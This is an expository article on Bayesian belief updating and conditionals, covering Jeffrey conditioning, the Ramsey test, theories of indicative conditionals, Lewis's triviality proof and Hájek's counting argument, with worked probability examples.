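# Updating Bayesian beliefs on conditional information

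## Degrees of belief, conditioning and "if" sentences

Bayesian epistemology treats belief as a matter of degree and asks how a person's degrees of belief should change as she learns. Most Bayesians accept one rule, called conditioning, for learning plain facts, but they have no agreed rule for learning conditionals, which are sentences of the form "if A, then B". People often learn from conditionals, as when a doctor tells a patient that if the rash spreads, the infection is bacterial, and the patient changes her beliefs. Philosophers have proposed several rules for such changes, but these give different results even in simple cases.

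### Belief as probability

The Bayesian picture starts with a set of possibilities, exactly one of which is actual. A proposition (probability theorists say "event") is the set of possibilities in which it is true. A function P represents a person's degrees of belief. It assigns each possibility a number no lower than 0, and these numbers sum to 1. The probability of a proposition is the sum of the numbers assigned to the possibilities in it. If P has a value for A and for B, it must also have one for ¬A (not-A), A∧B (A and B) and A∨B (A or B).

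In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001), someone picks a ball at random. 70% of the balls are red, and 60% of the red balls have a black spot. Suppose also that 10% of the other balls have a spot. A person who knows only these figures about the draw has the following degrees of belief.

| | Spot | No spot |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| Not red | 0.03 | 0.27 |

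The conditional probability of B given A, written P(B|A), is the share of A's probability that also belongs to B:

P(B|A) = P(A∧B) / P(A), provided P(A) is above 0.

The probability of a spot given red is 0.42/0.70, or 0.60. The probability of red given a spot is 0.42/0.45, or about 0.93.

### Conditioning

Now the person learns for certain that the ball has a spot. Conditioning is the rule that her new probability function, Q, should equal the old one conditional on what she learned: Q(X) = P(X|E) for every X, where E is the proposition learned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks the calculation into two steps. She first sets every possibility incompatible with E to zero, which here means the right-hand column. She then multiplies the remaining numbers, 0.42 and 0.03, by a common factor, 1/0.45, so that they sum to 1. The results are about 0.93 and 0.07,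 so her degree of belief that the ball is red has risen from 0.70 to about 0.93. A red spotted ball is still fourteen times as probable as a spotted ball of another colour. Keeping this ratio fixed is much of the rule's appeal, because E is true in both possibilities and so E alone gives her no reason to raise one relative to the other.

The rule requires E to be in the domain of P, because it divides P(X∧E) by P(E), and neither is defined otherwise. A review of Richard Jeffrey's *Subjective Probability* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes classical conditioning as conditioning on a proposition "explicitly contained in the agent's doxastic space", meaning the space over which she has beliefs.

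Even with a suitable E, conditioning is correct only under a further condition, which Jeffrey gives in *Bayesianism with a Human Face*. If E has positive probability before and after the change, then conditioning on E is correct if and only if Q(E) = 1 and Q(X|E) = P(X|E) for every X. The proof is that when Q(E) = 1, Q(X) equals Q(X|E), which the second clause equates with P(X|E). Philosophers call the second clause rigidity, the assumption that learning leaves the probabilities conditional on E unchanged. Suppose that, while catching sight of the spot, the person also overhears that somebody has painted spots on half of the balls that are not red. Then the probability of red given a spot is no longer 0.93, so rigidity fails, and conditioning on "the ball has a spot" gives the wrong answer because it leaves out what she overheard.

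The best-known argument for following the rule, due to David Lewis and Paul Teller, is the diachronic Dutch book. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the person by her own lights, that together lose her money whatever happens. "Diachronic" means that the bets come at different times. Suppose our person plans that, if she learns the ball is red, she will believe to degree 0.5 instead of 0.6 that it has a spot. A bookmaker who knows of the plan sells her two bets before the draw. The first costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if the ball is red and has a spot, but she gets her money back if the ball is not red. The second costs 7 cents and pays 10 cents if the ball is red. Both prices are fair by her present beliefs. If the ball is not red, she gets her 60 cents back and loses the 7 cents she paid for the second bet. If it is red, she makes 3 cents on the second bet, but she now values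 the first at only 50 cents. The bookmaker buys it back at that price, so she loses 10 cents on it and is again down 7 cents overall.

Some philosophers find this too practical a reason for a rule about belief and argue from accuracy instead. They treat a degree of belief as an estimate of a truth value, 1 for true and 0 for false, so a belief is more accurate the closer it is to the truth value. In *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism II*, Leitgeb and Pettigrew (2010) derive both the probability axioms and conditioning from the single norm that a person ought to minimise the inaccuracy of her beliefs. Roughly, of all the functions she could adopt on learning E, she should expect P(·|E) to be the most accurate, judging by her old beliefs about the possibilities that E leaves open.

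### When experience makes nothing certain

Often no proposition becomes certain. Jeffrey borrows an example from Diaconis and Zabell. You are about to hear a recording of Shakespeare, and you know that the reader is either Olivier or Gielgud, each about equally likely. After hearing the voice, you are 90% sure that it is Gielgud. Something definite in the sound justified the change, but hardly anyone could put it into a sentence, so there is no proposition E to condition on.

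Jeffrey's generalisation of the rule, now called Jeffrey conditioning, works with a partition, a set of propositions exactly one of which is true. Experience puts new probabilities on the members (or cells) E₁, …, Eₙ, and the rule carries the change through to everything else:

Q(X) = Q(E₁)·P(X|E₁) + … + Q(Eₙ)·P(X|Eₙ).

Suppose a customer in a badly lit shop knows that a piece of cloth is green, blue or violet, and has views about how likely cloth of each colour is to be wool. She glances at the cloth, and it looks greenish.

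| Colour | P before the glance | Q after the glance | P(wool given the colour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Blue | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Violet | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Before the glance, her probability for wool was 0.32 + 0.16 + 0.02 = 0.50. Afterwards it is 0.56 + 0.08 + 0.01 = 0.65. Had she become certain that the cloth was green, the formula would have given 0.80, as conditioning does. The two methods agree whenever someone becomes certain of the evidence. *Understanding Conditionalization* (Meacham 2015) gives E and ¬E weights of 1 and 0, which reduces the sum to P(X|E).

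Rigidity now has to hold for every cell. The glance may change how likely the cloth is to be green, but it must not change how likely the cloth is to be wool if green. If the customer also noticed a woolly texture, the glance did change that second probability, so colour is the wrong partition. She could use a finer one, with cells such as "green and wool". As Jeffrey points out, one can always make rigidity hold by making each cell a single possibility, but then the person has to supply every new probability herself and the rule has nothing left to calculate. The right partition also depends on more than how the cloth looks. In a variant from *The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning*, someone who already knows that the cloth is green but is unsure about the lighting may learn only about the lighting from the same sort of glance.

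The arguments for conditioning only partly carry over to Jeffrey's rule. Leitgeb and Pettigrew show that Jeffrey's rule conflicts with their accuracy norm unless one assumes rigidity. A Dutch book argument also supports the rule when rigidity holds. However, Trpin (2019), in *Jeffrey Conditionalization*, constructs sequences of uncertain but non-misleading observations for which following the rule is still not safe.

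### Two kinds of "if"

Anyone who knows that Kennedy was murdered accepts the sentence "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did". The sentence "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is far more doubtful, since it requires something like a second assassin standing by. Ernest Adams used this pair to distinguish indicative conditionals, which concern what is in fact the case, from counterfactual (or "subjunctive") conditionals, which concern what would have been the case. The conditionals discussed here are indicatives, written A→B, where A is the antecedent and B is the consequent.

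The line between indicative and counterfactual conditionals is not perfectly sharp. Someone warns you, "If you go in, you will get hurt". You stay outside, the roof falls in, and the warning becomes "If you had gone in, you would have got hurt". Some theorists therefore class conditionals with "will" as counterfactuals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on indicatives follows the traditional grouping, which counts them as indicative.

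Logic textbooks offer a simple stand-in for "if", the material conditional, written A⊃B. It is the proposition "not-A or B".

| A | B | A⊃B |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | false |
| false | true | true |
| false | false | true |

Everyone agrees with the second row, which makes "if A, then B" false when A is true and B is false, since otherwise we could not infer B from A and the conditional. The last two rows are problematic because they make A⊃B true whenever A is false, whatever A and B are about.

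### The Ramsey test

One can ask how a person decides whether to believe a conditional, rather than when the conditional is true. Frank Ramsey answered this question in a 1929 footnote. When two people argue about "If p, will q?" and neither is sure about p, he wrote, each adds p "hypothetically" to what she already knows and then debates q. In this way they settle how strongly to believe q given p. Philosophers call this procedure the Ramsey test. A person applies it by supposing p and then judging how likely q is on that supposition.

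With numerical degrees of belief, a person applies the test by setting aside the possibilities in which A is false and comparing the probabilities of the rest. If someone gives 0.4 to A∧B, 0.1 to A∧¬B and 0.5 to ¬A, supposing A leaves only the first two. B is then four times as likely as ¬B, so she believes "if A, then B" to degree 0.8, which is P(B|A). The test gives no result when P(A) is 0. This seems right for indicative conditionals, because a person who is sure that Ann is in Paris has no use for a conditional that begins "If Ann is not in Paris".

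The probability of the material conditional can be very different from the conditional probability. In another case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a speaker is 90% certain that Sue won't get a job offer, and thinks it only 10% likely that she will decline if she gets one. By the Ramsey test, "If they offer her the job, she will decline" has a probability of 0.10. The material conditional has a probability of 0.91, nearly all of it from the possibilities with no offer. The gap is always P(¬A) multiplied by P(¬B|A), so it is largest when the antecedent is unlikely and the consequent is unlikely given the antecedent.

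However, a person who runs the Ramsey test on a conditional only supposes that its antecedent is true. She finds out what she already thinks of the conditional, and her degrees of belief are still P afterwards. The test does not determine the degrees of belief Q she should have after learning from someone she trusts that the conditional holds.

### What does one learn from an "if"?

In the ball example, someone who has inspected the balls says, "If the ball is red, it very probably has a spot", and the listener takes this to mean that the probability of a spot given red is 0.9, where she had 0.6. To condition, she needs a proposition E that is true in some of her possibilities and false in others, so that she can set the latter to zero and divide the rest by P(E). Each of her possibilities is a ball with a colour and with or without a spot, so "red" and "spotted" are propositions of this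 kind. "The probability of a spot given red is 0.9" is not, because it describes a ratio between numbers in the table, which is a feature of the whole distribution. She can use "not", "and" and "or" to build a proposition that resembles the conditional, A⊃B, but its probability is not P(B|A), as Sue's case showed. Whether some richer proposition would do better is a question for the theory of what conditionals mean.

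Bayesians have admitted the difficulty for decades, and McNamara collects some of their admissions in *Learning ‘If’* (2024). Brian Skyrms wrote in 1980 that Bayesians have "no clear conception" of what updating on a conditional might be, and Igor Douven wrote in 2012 that it seems "very different from standard Bayesian updating". Exempting conditionals from the rule seems to leave people open to a Dutch book. In *Dutch Books, Indicative Conditionals, and Rational Updating*, McNamara and Zhang note that people's intuitive judgements about conditionals sometimes seem to conflict with conditioning and so appear open to a Dutch book, but they argue that this appearance is misleading.

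According to *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning*, conditioning is appropriate when experience brings a new certainty and leaves conditional beliefs unchanged. Jeffrey's rule has a similar requirement, called rigidity: the probabilities of the cells change, but the probabilities given each cell stay the same. Someone who learns a conditional seems to do the reverse, because a conditional probability changes first and she then has to work out what happens to the rest.

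The listener could still use Jeffrey's formula if she knew the new probability of every cell. In this example, the cells are "red with a spot", "red without" and "not red", which start at 0.42, 0.28 and 0.30. The information she heard requires only that the first probability be nine times the second. The values 0.63, 0.07 and 0.30 meet that requirement and leave her belief that the ball is red at 0.70. The values 0.27, 0.03 and 0.70 also meet it but lower that belief to 0.30, while 0.81, 0.09 and 0.10 meet it and raise the belief to 0.90. To choose between them, she needs either a further principle, such as the one in Adams conditioning that keeps the probability of the antecedent fixed, or a proposition to condition on.

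## Whether a conditional is a proposition with a probability

A listener could condition on "If the ball is red, it has a spot" if the sentence expressed a proposition she had already given a probability. Philosophers disagree about whether it does. Some identify A→B with the material conditional A⊃B and attribute the odd results to how people converse. Robert Stalnaker gave it truth conditions that also depend on what happens in other possible worlds. Ernest Adams and Dorothy Edgington deny that it has ordinary truth conditions. If they are right, P(X|A→B) is undefined and the listener cannot condition on the sentence.

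### The material conditional with a supplement

The case for reading "if A, B" as A⊃B begins with how little you need to know to accept a conditional. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a bag holds two balls, x and y, and all you know about their colour is that at least one is red. You can then be sure that if x is not red, y is. You have ruled out only the case in which neither ball is red, which is the only case that makes the material conditional false. If the conditional could also be false in some case where x is red, you would not yet be justified in being sure of it.

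The material reading of conditionals has a problem with antecedents that one thinks unlikely. In *Do Conditionals Have Truth Conditions?*, Edgington (1986) imagines an opinion poll before a British election. An honest respondent answers "Yes" to "The Labour Party won't win" and "No" to "If the Labour Party wins, the next government will dismantle the National Health Service". Both answers are sensible. But on the material reading the first statement (¬A) entails the second (A⊃B), so the respondent is as inconsistent as someone who says "Yes" to "It's red and square" and "No" to "It's red".

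Paul Grice's defence relied on the difference between what is true and what is reasonable to say. Someone who knows that John is in the pub, and says he is in the pub or the library, tells the truth but misleads, because she could have been more informative. Grice thought a conditional is misleading in the same way when the speaker believes it only because she thinks its antecedent false. This explanation works for "or", because a person who is sure that John is in the pub will agree to the disjunction if you simply ask her opinion of it. It does not work for "if", because Edgington's respondent still says "No" when the pollster wants only an opinion.

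Frank Jackson argued that the meaning of "if", like that of "but", includes something beyond its truth conditions. On his theory, a speaker who says "if A, then B" asserts A⊃B and also signals that her belief in it is robust with respect to A, meaning that P(A⊃B|A) is also high. Given A, the material conditional is true exactly when B is, so P(A⊃B|A) equals P(B|A). This explains why people are willing to assert conditionals when P(B|A) is high. David Lewis first accepted Grice's account, but in a 1986 postscript to *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities* he adopted Jackson's instead. One of his reasons was the remark "Fred will not study, and if he does he still won't pass". If Grice were right, nobody who was ready to deny the antecedent would bother to add the conditional. Jackson's account explains that the speaker adds it for a hearer who thinks Fred may study after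 all.

Jackson's theory fits what people assert better than what they believe. It implies that someone who is confident of a Labour defeat should regard the conditional about the health service as probably true but oddly put, but people do not. The probability of A⊃B also wrongly rises when A becomes less likely and the probability of B given A stays the same. Suppose there is a 50% chance of snow tonight, and a 20% chance that the road will be impassable if it snows. The material conditional then has a probability of 0.6. If the forecast improves and the chance of snow falls to 25%, its probability rises to 0.8, although the chance that the road will be impassable if it snows is still 20%.

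A more recent argument for reading the conditional as A⊃B concerns testimony, so it bears directly on updating. Timothy Williamson imagines an accident at a nuclear plant. When the detector works, all the warning lights are red if the core is overheating and green if it is not. When the detector is out of order, each light is red or green at random. One engineer, who can see just one light, which is red, reports, "If the detector is working, the core is overheating". Another, who can see just one light, which is green, reports, "If the detector is working, the core is not overheating". The controller trusts them both. On the supposition that the detector works, she cannot give a high probability both to the core overheating and to it not overheating. But she can accept both material conditionals, which together imply, correctly, that the detector is not working.

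Edgington replies in her Stanford Encyclopedia entry that such cases are unusual. Suppose a doctor tells you that "If you catch this virus, you will become seriously ill" is improbable. This gives you no reason to expect to catch the virus. It would if the doctor meant A⊃B, because A⊃B is improbable only when A∧¬B is probable, which here means that you will probably catch the virus and not become seriously ill. All parties agree that a speaker who asserts A→B outright is committed to A⊃B, but her hearer may learn more than that.

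### Stalnaker's nearest worlds

Stalnaker wanted a conditional that could be false when its antecedent is false. Under his 1968 rule, A→B is true if B is true in the possible world where A is true and which otherwise differs least from the actual world, and false if B is false there. When A is actually true, that world is the actual one, so the conditional is true exactly when B is. When A is false, the conditional's truth depends on other facts. For example, if a wire is dead, "If you touch that wire, you will get an electric shock" is false even if nobody touches it. The poll respondent is therefore consistent.

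Stalnaker's rule, however, has trouble with the cases that favoured the material conditional. Edgington complains to John that he never answered her letter, and he says he posted a reply weeks ago. She is not sure whether to believe him, but she is sure that if he posted it, she didn't receive it, since she knows she received nothing. On Stalnaker's rule, her knowledge that she received nothing seems not to be enough. If John posted nothing, the truth of the conditional depends on whether the reply went astray in the nearest world where he did post one, and she has no idea whether it did.

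Stalnaker answers that nearness depends on context. For an indicative conditional, worlds that speaker and hearer have not ruled out count as nearer than worlds that they have. Edgington has ruled out every world in which a reply arrived, so the nearest world in which John posted one is a world where it did not arrive. This answer requires the sentence to express different propositions as people's information changes. It also does not cover cases in which they rule nothing out. If you are 95% sure that A or B is true and 50% sure of A, you should be 90% sure that if A is false, B is true. But you have not ruled out worlds where both are false, and Stalnaker has not explained why the nearest ¬A-world should probably be a B-world.

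In the most direct counterexample, you draw one of 100 straws, of which 90 are 10 cm long, one is 11 cm and nine are 20 cm. The natural answer to how likely it is that if your straw is over 10 cm, it is under 15 cm, is 10%, because only one of the ten longer straws is under 15 cm. But if you draw a 10 cm straw, the most similar world in which it is over 10 cm is presumably one where it is 11 cm. The conditional is then true for all 90 of the 10 cm straws as well as the 11 cm straw, so similarity gives it a probability of 91%. This suggests that similarity is the wrong notion for indicative conditionals, though Stalnaker could reply that his theory leaves the nearness relation open.

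### The suppositional view

According to Adams and Edgington, a person who judges that if A, then B applies the Ramsey test by supposing A and judging B under that supposition. She does not combine A and B into a further proposition and judge whether it is true.

Edgington argues that no proposition can meet two requirements on a conditional. Someone who has ruled out A∧¬B but not A should be certain of the conditional, as with the balls in the bag. Someone who thinks A unlikely must also be free to think the conditional unlikely, as the poll respondent does. Suppose A→B is a proposition. If A⊃B entails it, then it is true whenever A is false, and the respondent is inconsistent again. If A⊃B does not entail it, then it can be false even when A∧¬B is ruled out, so you cannot be certain about the balls. Conditional probability meets both requirements, because P(B|A) is 1 whenever A∧¬B has probability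 0 and A does not, and it can be arbitrarily low no matter how unlikely A is.

The main difficulty for this view is that conditionals occur inside longer sentences. "If it broke if it was dropped, it was fragile" makes sense when said of a glass, but its antecedent seems to be a conditional, which on this view is neither true nor false and so cannot be supposed true. Followers of Adams paraphrase such sentences where they can, reading "It's not the case that if A, B" as "If A, not B", but they have no general theory of them. This difficulty counts for less because the rival views also handle such sentences poorly. On the material reading, "If A, B, or if not-A, B" is a tautology, so in Edgington's example, anyone who rejects "If the Conservatives lose, Thatcher will resign" must accept "If the Conservatives win, Thatcher will resign".

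### Stalnaker's thesis and Adams' thesis

Edgington gives the conditional "if a fair die lands on an even number, it will land on six" a probability of 1/3, because six is one of the three even numbers. This is the conditional probability, and most people would presumably give the same answer. The material conditional would have a probability of 2/3, since it is true if the die lands on 1, 3, 5 or 6. Stalnaker's truth conditions can also give 1/3 if one chooses the nearest worlds suitably. For example, if the nearest even worlds to rolls of 1, 3 and 5 are rolls of 2, 4 and 6 respectively, the conditional is true only if the die lands on 5 or 6.

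Stalnaker (1970), in *Probability and Conditionals*, made the agreement a general requirement. Stalnaker's thesis, as this literature calls it, is that P(A→B) = P(B|A) whenever P(A) is above 0, where A→B is a proposition and P(A→B) is the probability that it is true. The thesis is attractive for the theory of updating because the listener who gives probability 0.6 to a spot given red would already have the proposition "if the ball is red, it has a spot" in her domain, with probability 0.6, and could condition on it.

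Adams' thesis is weaker than Stalnaker's. It says that the degree to which A→B is acceptable equals P(B|A), but leaves open whether the conditional can be true. Jackson can therefore accept it, as can someone who thinks that conditionals do not express propositions. *A misleading triviality argument* notes that the theses also differ in scope, since Stalnaker's also covers conditionals that contain other conditionals, whereas Adams' covers only those whose parts are plain factual sentences. The labels are not used consistently, and *Probability and triviality* gives both as names for one equation. Adams himself first wrote of "assertibility" and later deliberately switched to "probability". Ciardelli and Ommundsen follow his later usage in *Probabilities of conditionals*, so when they speak of the probability of a conditional, they do not mean the probability that anything is true.

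### Lewis's proof

Lewis himself once hoped to equate the probability of a conditional with the corresponding conditional probability. Wolfgang Schwarz discusses a passage in an abandoned 1969 textbook where Lewis suggests a way to do this. Lewis (1976) refuted the idea in *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities*, at least for a conditional with one fixed meaning.

The proof takes five lines if we assume that A→B is a proposition, that A∧B and A∧¬B both have positive probability, and that Stalnaker's thesis holds for everyone's degrees of belief before and after they learn something.

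1. P(A→B) = P(A→B|B)·P(B) + P(A→B|¬B)·P(¬B). This is the law of total probability, which holds for any proposition.
2. P(A→B|B) = P(B|A∧B) = 1. The thesis, applied to P conditioned on B, gives the first equality. The second holds because B is certain given A and B.
3. P(A→B|¬B) = P(B|A∧¬B) = 0. The thesis, applied to P conditioned on ¬B, gives the first equality, and B is impossible given ¬B.
4. P(A→B) = 1·P(B) + 0·P(¬B) = P(B), by putting lines 2 and 3 into line 1.
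5. P(B|A) = P(B), because the thesis applied to P itself says that P(A→B) = P(B|A).

So A would have to be irrelevant to B, whatever A and B are. If A is "even" and B is "six" for the die, line 5 implies that 1/3 equals 1/6. Lewis called this a triviality result because only a trivial probability function, one with too few possibilities to fit the assumptions, can avoid this contradiction.

The assumption in lines 2 and 3 that matters for updating is that belief in a conditional changes by conditioning, as belief in a plain fact would. Suppose someone learns B and moves from P to Q. The thesis requires her new belief in the conditional, Q(A→B), to equal Q(B|A), which is 1. But line 2 is about P(A→B|B), a ratio between two of her old beliefs. Q(A→B) equals P(A→B|B) only if her belief in the conditional changes by conditioning on B. Line 3 relies on the same assumption about learning ¬B.

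One can object that ¬B is a peculiar thing to learn, since the negation of a proposition specific enough to be somebody's total evidence is usually too vague to be total evidence itself. Lewis (1986) accepted this point in *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities II* and repaired the proof. He conditioned on each member of a finite partition consisting of all the bodies of total evidence the person might have at a given time. If the consequent C is one of these, it is impossible given any of the others, so the other terms in the sum are zero and P(C|A) = P(C) follows as before.

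A more cautious objector says that reasonable people never condition, because conditioning gives probability 0 to everything that conflicts with the evidence, and no later conditioning can undo that. Lewis agreed that never conditioning is a good policy for fallible people, and extended his result to Jeffrey conditioning. The die shows why the extension works. If experience raises the probability of six while every probability given six, and every probability given not-six, stays fixed, and "if even, six" is a proposition, then Jeffrey's formula makes the proposition's probability rise in a straight line as the probability of six rises. But the probability of six given even rises along a curve. It is 1/3 when six has probability 1/6, 5/9 when six has probability 1/3, and 5/7 when six has probability 1/2, whereas a straight line through the first two values would reach 7/9 at the third.

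Not everyone thinks the thesis has to hold after every change of belief. Fitelson (2019), in *How to model the probabilities of conditionals*, argues that Lewis's argument depends on an implausibly strong view of what makes a constraint on belief a requirement of rationality, a view Lewis later abandoned in other contexts. Anyone who accepts this reply must still answer an argument against the thesis that involves no change of belief.

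### Hájek's counting argument

Alan Hájek published that argument in 1989. *The Fall of "Adams' Thesis"?* (Hájek 2012) restates the conclusion that a probability function that takes finitely many values has more distinct conditional probabilities than unconditional ones, so some conditional probabilities match no unconditional probability.

A roll of a fair die gives six possible worlds, one for each face, each with probability 1/6. For "If I don't roll a 1, I'll roll a 2", the conditional probability is 1/5, because five equally likely faces remain once 1 is ruled out. But a proposition is a set of worlds, so its probability here must be a multiple of 1/6. Whichever proposition we choose as the meaning of the conditional, its probability can't equal the conditional probability of 1/5.

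Unlike with "if even, six", no choice of nearest worlds makes Stalnaker's semantics satisfy the thesis here. The conditional is true in the world where the die lands on 2 and false where it lands on 3, 4, 5 or 6. Where it lands on 1, the conditional is true or false depending on which world is nearest. Its probability is therefore either 2/6 or 1/6, but the thesis requires 1/5.

### The ways out and what they leave to condition on

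Lewis concluded that the thesis is false. He held that conditionals are propositions but that their probabilities are not conditional probabilities, so something else must explain why assertability follows P(B|A). Stalnaker also came to reject the thesis in its general form, after proving that if his semantics is right, it cannot hold for all propositions, even in a single belief state. If conditionals are propositions, conditioning on one is straightforward. The learner sets to zero the probability of the worlds where A⊃B is false, or of the worlds whose nearest A-world is a ¬B-world, and rescales the rest. Either way Q(B|A) becomes 1. The effects on the probability of A depend on which proposition she uses, and are sometimes strange. Neither proposition can represent what a listener learns when told that the probability of a spot given red is 0.9, since conditioning on either makes a spot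 certain given red.

Another response keeps both the thesis and the claim that conditionals are propositions, but drops the assumption that six worlds are enough. In *Tenable conditionals*, Williams (2010) points out that Hájek's argument distinguishes worlds only by their non-conditional facts. If two possibilities can agree on how the die lands but differ in which conditionals are true, there are more than six possibilities. Sixty equally likely possibilities, ten for each face, would include a set of the right size for every simple conditional about the die, because 60 is divisible by every whole number from 1 to 6. The same argument then applies to conditionals about the sixty possibilities themselves ("if not this one, that one" would need a probability of 1/59). Williams therefore defends the thesis only for conditionals whose antecedent and consequent contain no "if". He builds on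 a construction by Bas van Fraassen, one of several theories that give conditionals finer truth conditions.

The refinement does not by itself answer Lewis, whose proof works with any number of possibilities. Williams answers him by changing the update rule. Under the new rule, someone who learns something should lose as little information as possible while becoming certain of the evidence and keeping the thesis true. Conditionals are then propositions with the right probabilities, but conditioning alone can no longer account for all learning.

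Others let the proposition that A→B expresses vary with the probability function. Lewis admitted in a footnote that his proofs do not apply to this hypothesis. However, it makes conditioning on a conditional ambiguous, because the proposition that had the right probability before the update may not be the one the sentence expresses afterwards. Ciardelli and Ommundsen add a case in which a single utterance would need two contents. Alice, Bea and Carla have each drawn a marble from an urn that held one red, one blue and one yellow. Alice has red, Bea has blue, and neither can see the others' marbles. An observer says, "If Carla did not draw yellow, she drew blue". Alice can fully accept this and Bea can fully reject it. If they were judging the same proposition, it would be true in every world Alice considers possible and false in every world Bea considers possible. No proposition can meet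 both conditions, because Alice and Bea both consider the actual world possible. A shift of meaning also does not help with Hájek's die, because no set of the six worlds has probability 1/5.

The suppositional view avoids these problems by denying that conditionals are propositions. Lewis's proof then fails at its first line, which treats A→B as a proposition that can overlap with B, and Hájek's count shows only what suppositionalists already believe. But on this view conditioning on a conditional makes no sense, because there is no set of worlds where the conditional is false whose probability the learner could set to zero. Any rule for learning a conditional must therefore operate directly on Q(B|A), as Adams conditioning does.

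Hájek thinks the counting argument also refutes this position. If acceptability always equals conditional probability, it comes in more degrees than probability does. With the die, some conditional is acceptable to degree 1/5, but no proposition about the die has probability 1/5. Hájek finds this implausible because one would expect "assertibility" to be coarser than probability, and he says the same of "acceptability" and "assentability".

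Ciardelli and Ommundsen's account suggests a reply. Supposing that the die does not land on 1 means dropping one world and rescaling the other five, so that each has probability 1/5. The finer degree is an ordinary probability in a smaller space, and the person needs no finer discrimination than she used to give each face 1/6. The arithmetic also shows this, since P(B|A) is the ratio of P(A∧B) to P(A), and a ratio of two coarse quantities can take more values than either. Hájek's expectation would be reasonable if acceptability were probability with some detail left out, but a suppositionalist does not claim that it is. The reply seems sufficient, though it commits the suppositionalist to the view that accepting a conditional is a different kind of attitude from believing a fact.

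Ciardelli and Ommundsen nevertheless want to call these degrees probabilities, so they have to give up the law of total probability for conditionals. They illustrate its failure with a ticket that you draw from one of two boxes, chosen at random. Each box holds 100 tickets. In Box 1, 90 tickets are red and 81 of those have a dot. In Box 2, 10 are red and one of those has a dot. How likely is it that if you drew a red ticket, it had a dot? The answer is 9/10 given Box 1 and 1/10 given Box 2, which the law averages to 1/2. But all 200 tickets were equally likely to be drawn, 100 of them are red, and 82 of the red ones have a dot, so the answer should be 82%. The average is wrong because it weights the boxes equally, although a red ticket has a 90% chance of having come from Box 1. Line 1 of Lewis's proof relies on the law, so it also fails if the law fails for conditionals.

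The rule that a conjunction is never more probable than either of its parts also seems to fail. Suppose someone says of a die roll, "If it's even, it's a two, and if it's odd, it's a one or a three." This amounts to saying that the die landed on 1, 2 or 3, which has probability 1/2, but the first half of the sentence has a probability of only 1/3. Lewis saw no point in calling such quantities "probabilities". Ciardelli and Ommundsen reply that people judged things likely and unlikely before anyone wrote down axioms, and that a theory of those judgements may depart from the axioms, just as a non-classical logic can still be a theory of what follows from what.

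Whatever they are called, the numbers assigned to conditionals do not let us update on a conditional by conditioning. Once conditionals break the classical laws, the ratio of P(X∧E) to P(E) is not guaranteed to measure anything when E is a conditional. Ciardelli and Ommundsen explain how to find the probability of a conditional given a fact, which is to suppose the fact and then apply the Ramsey test, but they do not define the probability of a fact given a conditional, which the listener in the ball example needs.

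## How learning a plain fact changes belief in a conditional

Conditioning is problematic even when you learn an ordinary fact, if some of the beliefs you need to revise are in conditionals. Ciardelli and Ommundsen show this with a roll of a fair die whose result has not been announced. Call 1, 2 and 3 the low numbers, and consider "If the die landed low, it landed on 2". One of the three low numbers is 2, so it seems you should give the conditional a probability of 1/3. Then you learn that the die landed on an even number. The only low even number is 2, so you become certain of the conditional.

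Conditioning cannot take you from 1/3 to certainty here. Write C for the conditional and E for "the die landed even", and suppose that C is a proposition. A conjunction of propositions is never more probable than either part, so P(C∧E) is at most P(C), and therefore

P(C|E) = P(C∧E)/P(E) ≤ P(C)/P(E) = (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3.

Goldstein and Santorio (2021), in *Probability for epistemic modalities*, give a variant where conditioning yields an exact value. The conditional "If the die did not land on 2 or 4, it landed on 6" (C) starts with probability 1/4 and also becomes certain once you learn that the die landed even (E). C can't be true if the die landed on 1, 3 or 5, so it entails E, and P(C∧E) equals P(C). Conditioning on E therefore gives (1/4)/(1/2), or 1/2.

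A defender of conditioning could reject one of the two judgements, but neither is easy to reject. The second is hard to reject because learning E rules out 1 and 3, the only low numbers other than 2, and it is hard to see what you could still doubt about the conditional. To reject the first, the defender would have to say that C started at 1/2 or more, since otherwise conditioning on E could not make it certain.

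### Probability under a supposition

Ciardelli and Ommundsen keep both judgements and deny that C is a proposition. They take its probability to be whatever the Ramsey test gives. Before the news, supposing "low" leaves 1, 2 and 3, so C has probability 1/3. The news removes 1, 3 and 5 by ordinary conditioning. Supposing "low" then leaves only 2, so C has probability 1. Beliefs about how the die landed still follow the standard rule. Only the probability of C departs from it, because that probability was always a conditional one, and the news changes it from P(2|low) to P(2|low∧even).

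Learning something you already thought likely can raise a conditional probability much more than it could raise the probability of a proposition that started at the same value. Ciardelli and Ommundsen prove this in general, and a fair lottery with 100 tickets and one winner illustrates it. The probability that ticket 1 won, given that one of the first ten tickets won, is 0.1. Suppose you learn that none of tickets 2 to 10 won, which you already thought 91% likely. You are now certain that if one of the first ten won, ticket 1 did. The same news could raise the probability of a proposition from 0.1 to at most 0.1/0.91, or about 0.11.

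The lottery also shows that a familiar pattern of reasoning fails for conditionals. It is very likely that none of tickets 2 to 10 won, and the conditional is certain given that, yet it is unlikely overall. Ciardelli and Ommundsen use this to answer Vann McGee's well-known objection to Adams' thesis. In McGee's example, Murdoch has drowned in his garden lake, apparently by accident. A man who is probably Sherlock Holmes, but may be a fraud, tells you that Brown almost certainly murdered Murdoch, and that if Brown didn't, someone else did. McGee reasons that since the man is probably the infallible Holmes, you should think the conditional probable. But suppose you give 0.89 to Holmes being genuine and Brown guilty, 0.01 to Holmes being genuine and someone else guilty, and 0.10 to a fraud and an accident. If Brown didn't do it, the man is most likely a fraud, and the probability that someone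 else did is only 0.01/0.11, about 0.09. McGee's argument has the same form as the bad argument about the lottery, so it does not show that this low figure is wrong.

The die example also shows which part of Lewis's triviality proof to question. Stalnaker's equation gives the right number both before and after the news, but the step that equates the new belief in the conditional, Q(C), with the old ratio P(C|E) fails. Contextualists, who think that C expresses different propositions as people's beliefs change, reject the same step, as Fusco and Mandelkern (2024) point out in *Day 4*, a handout for a course on conditionals.

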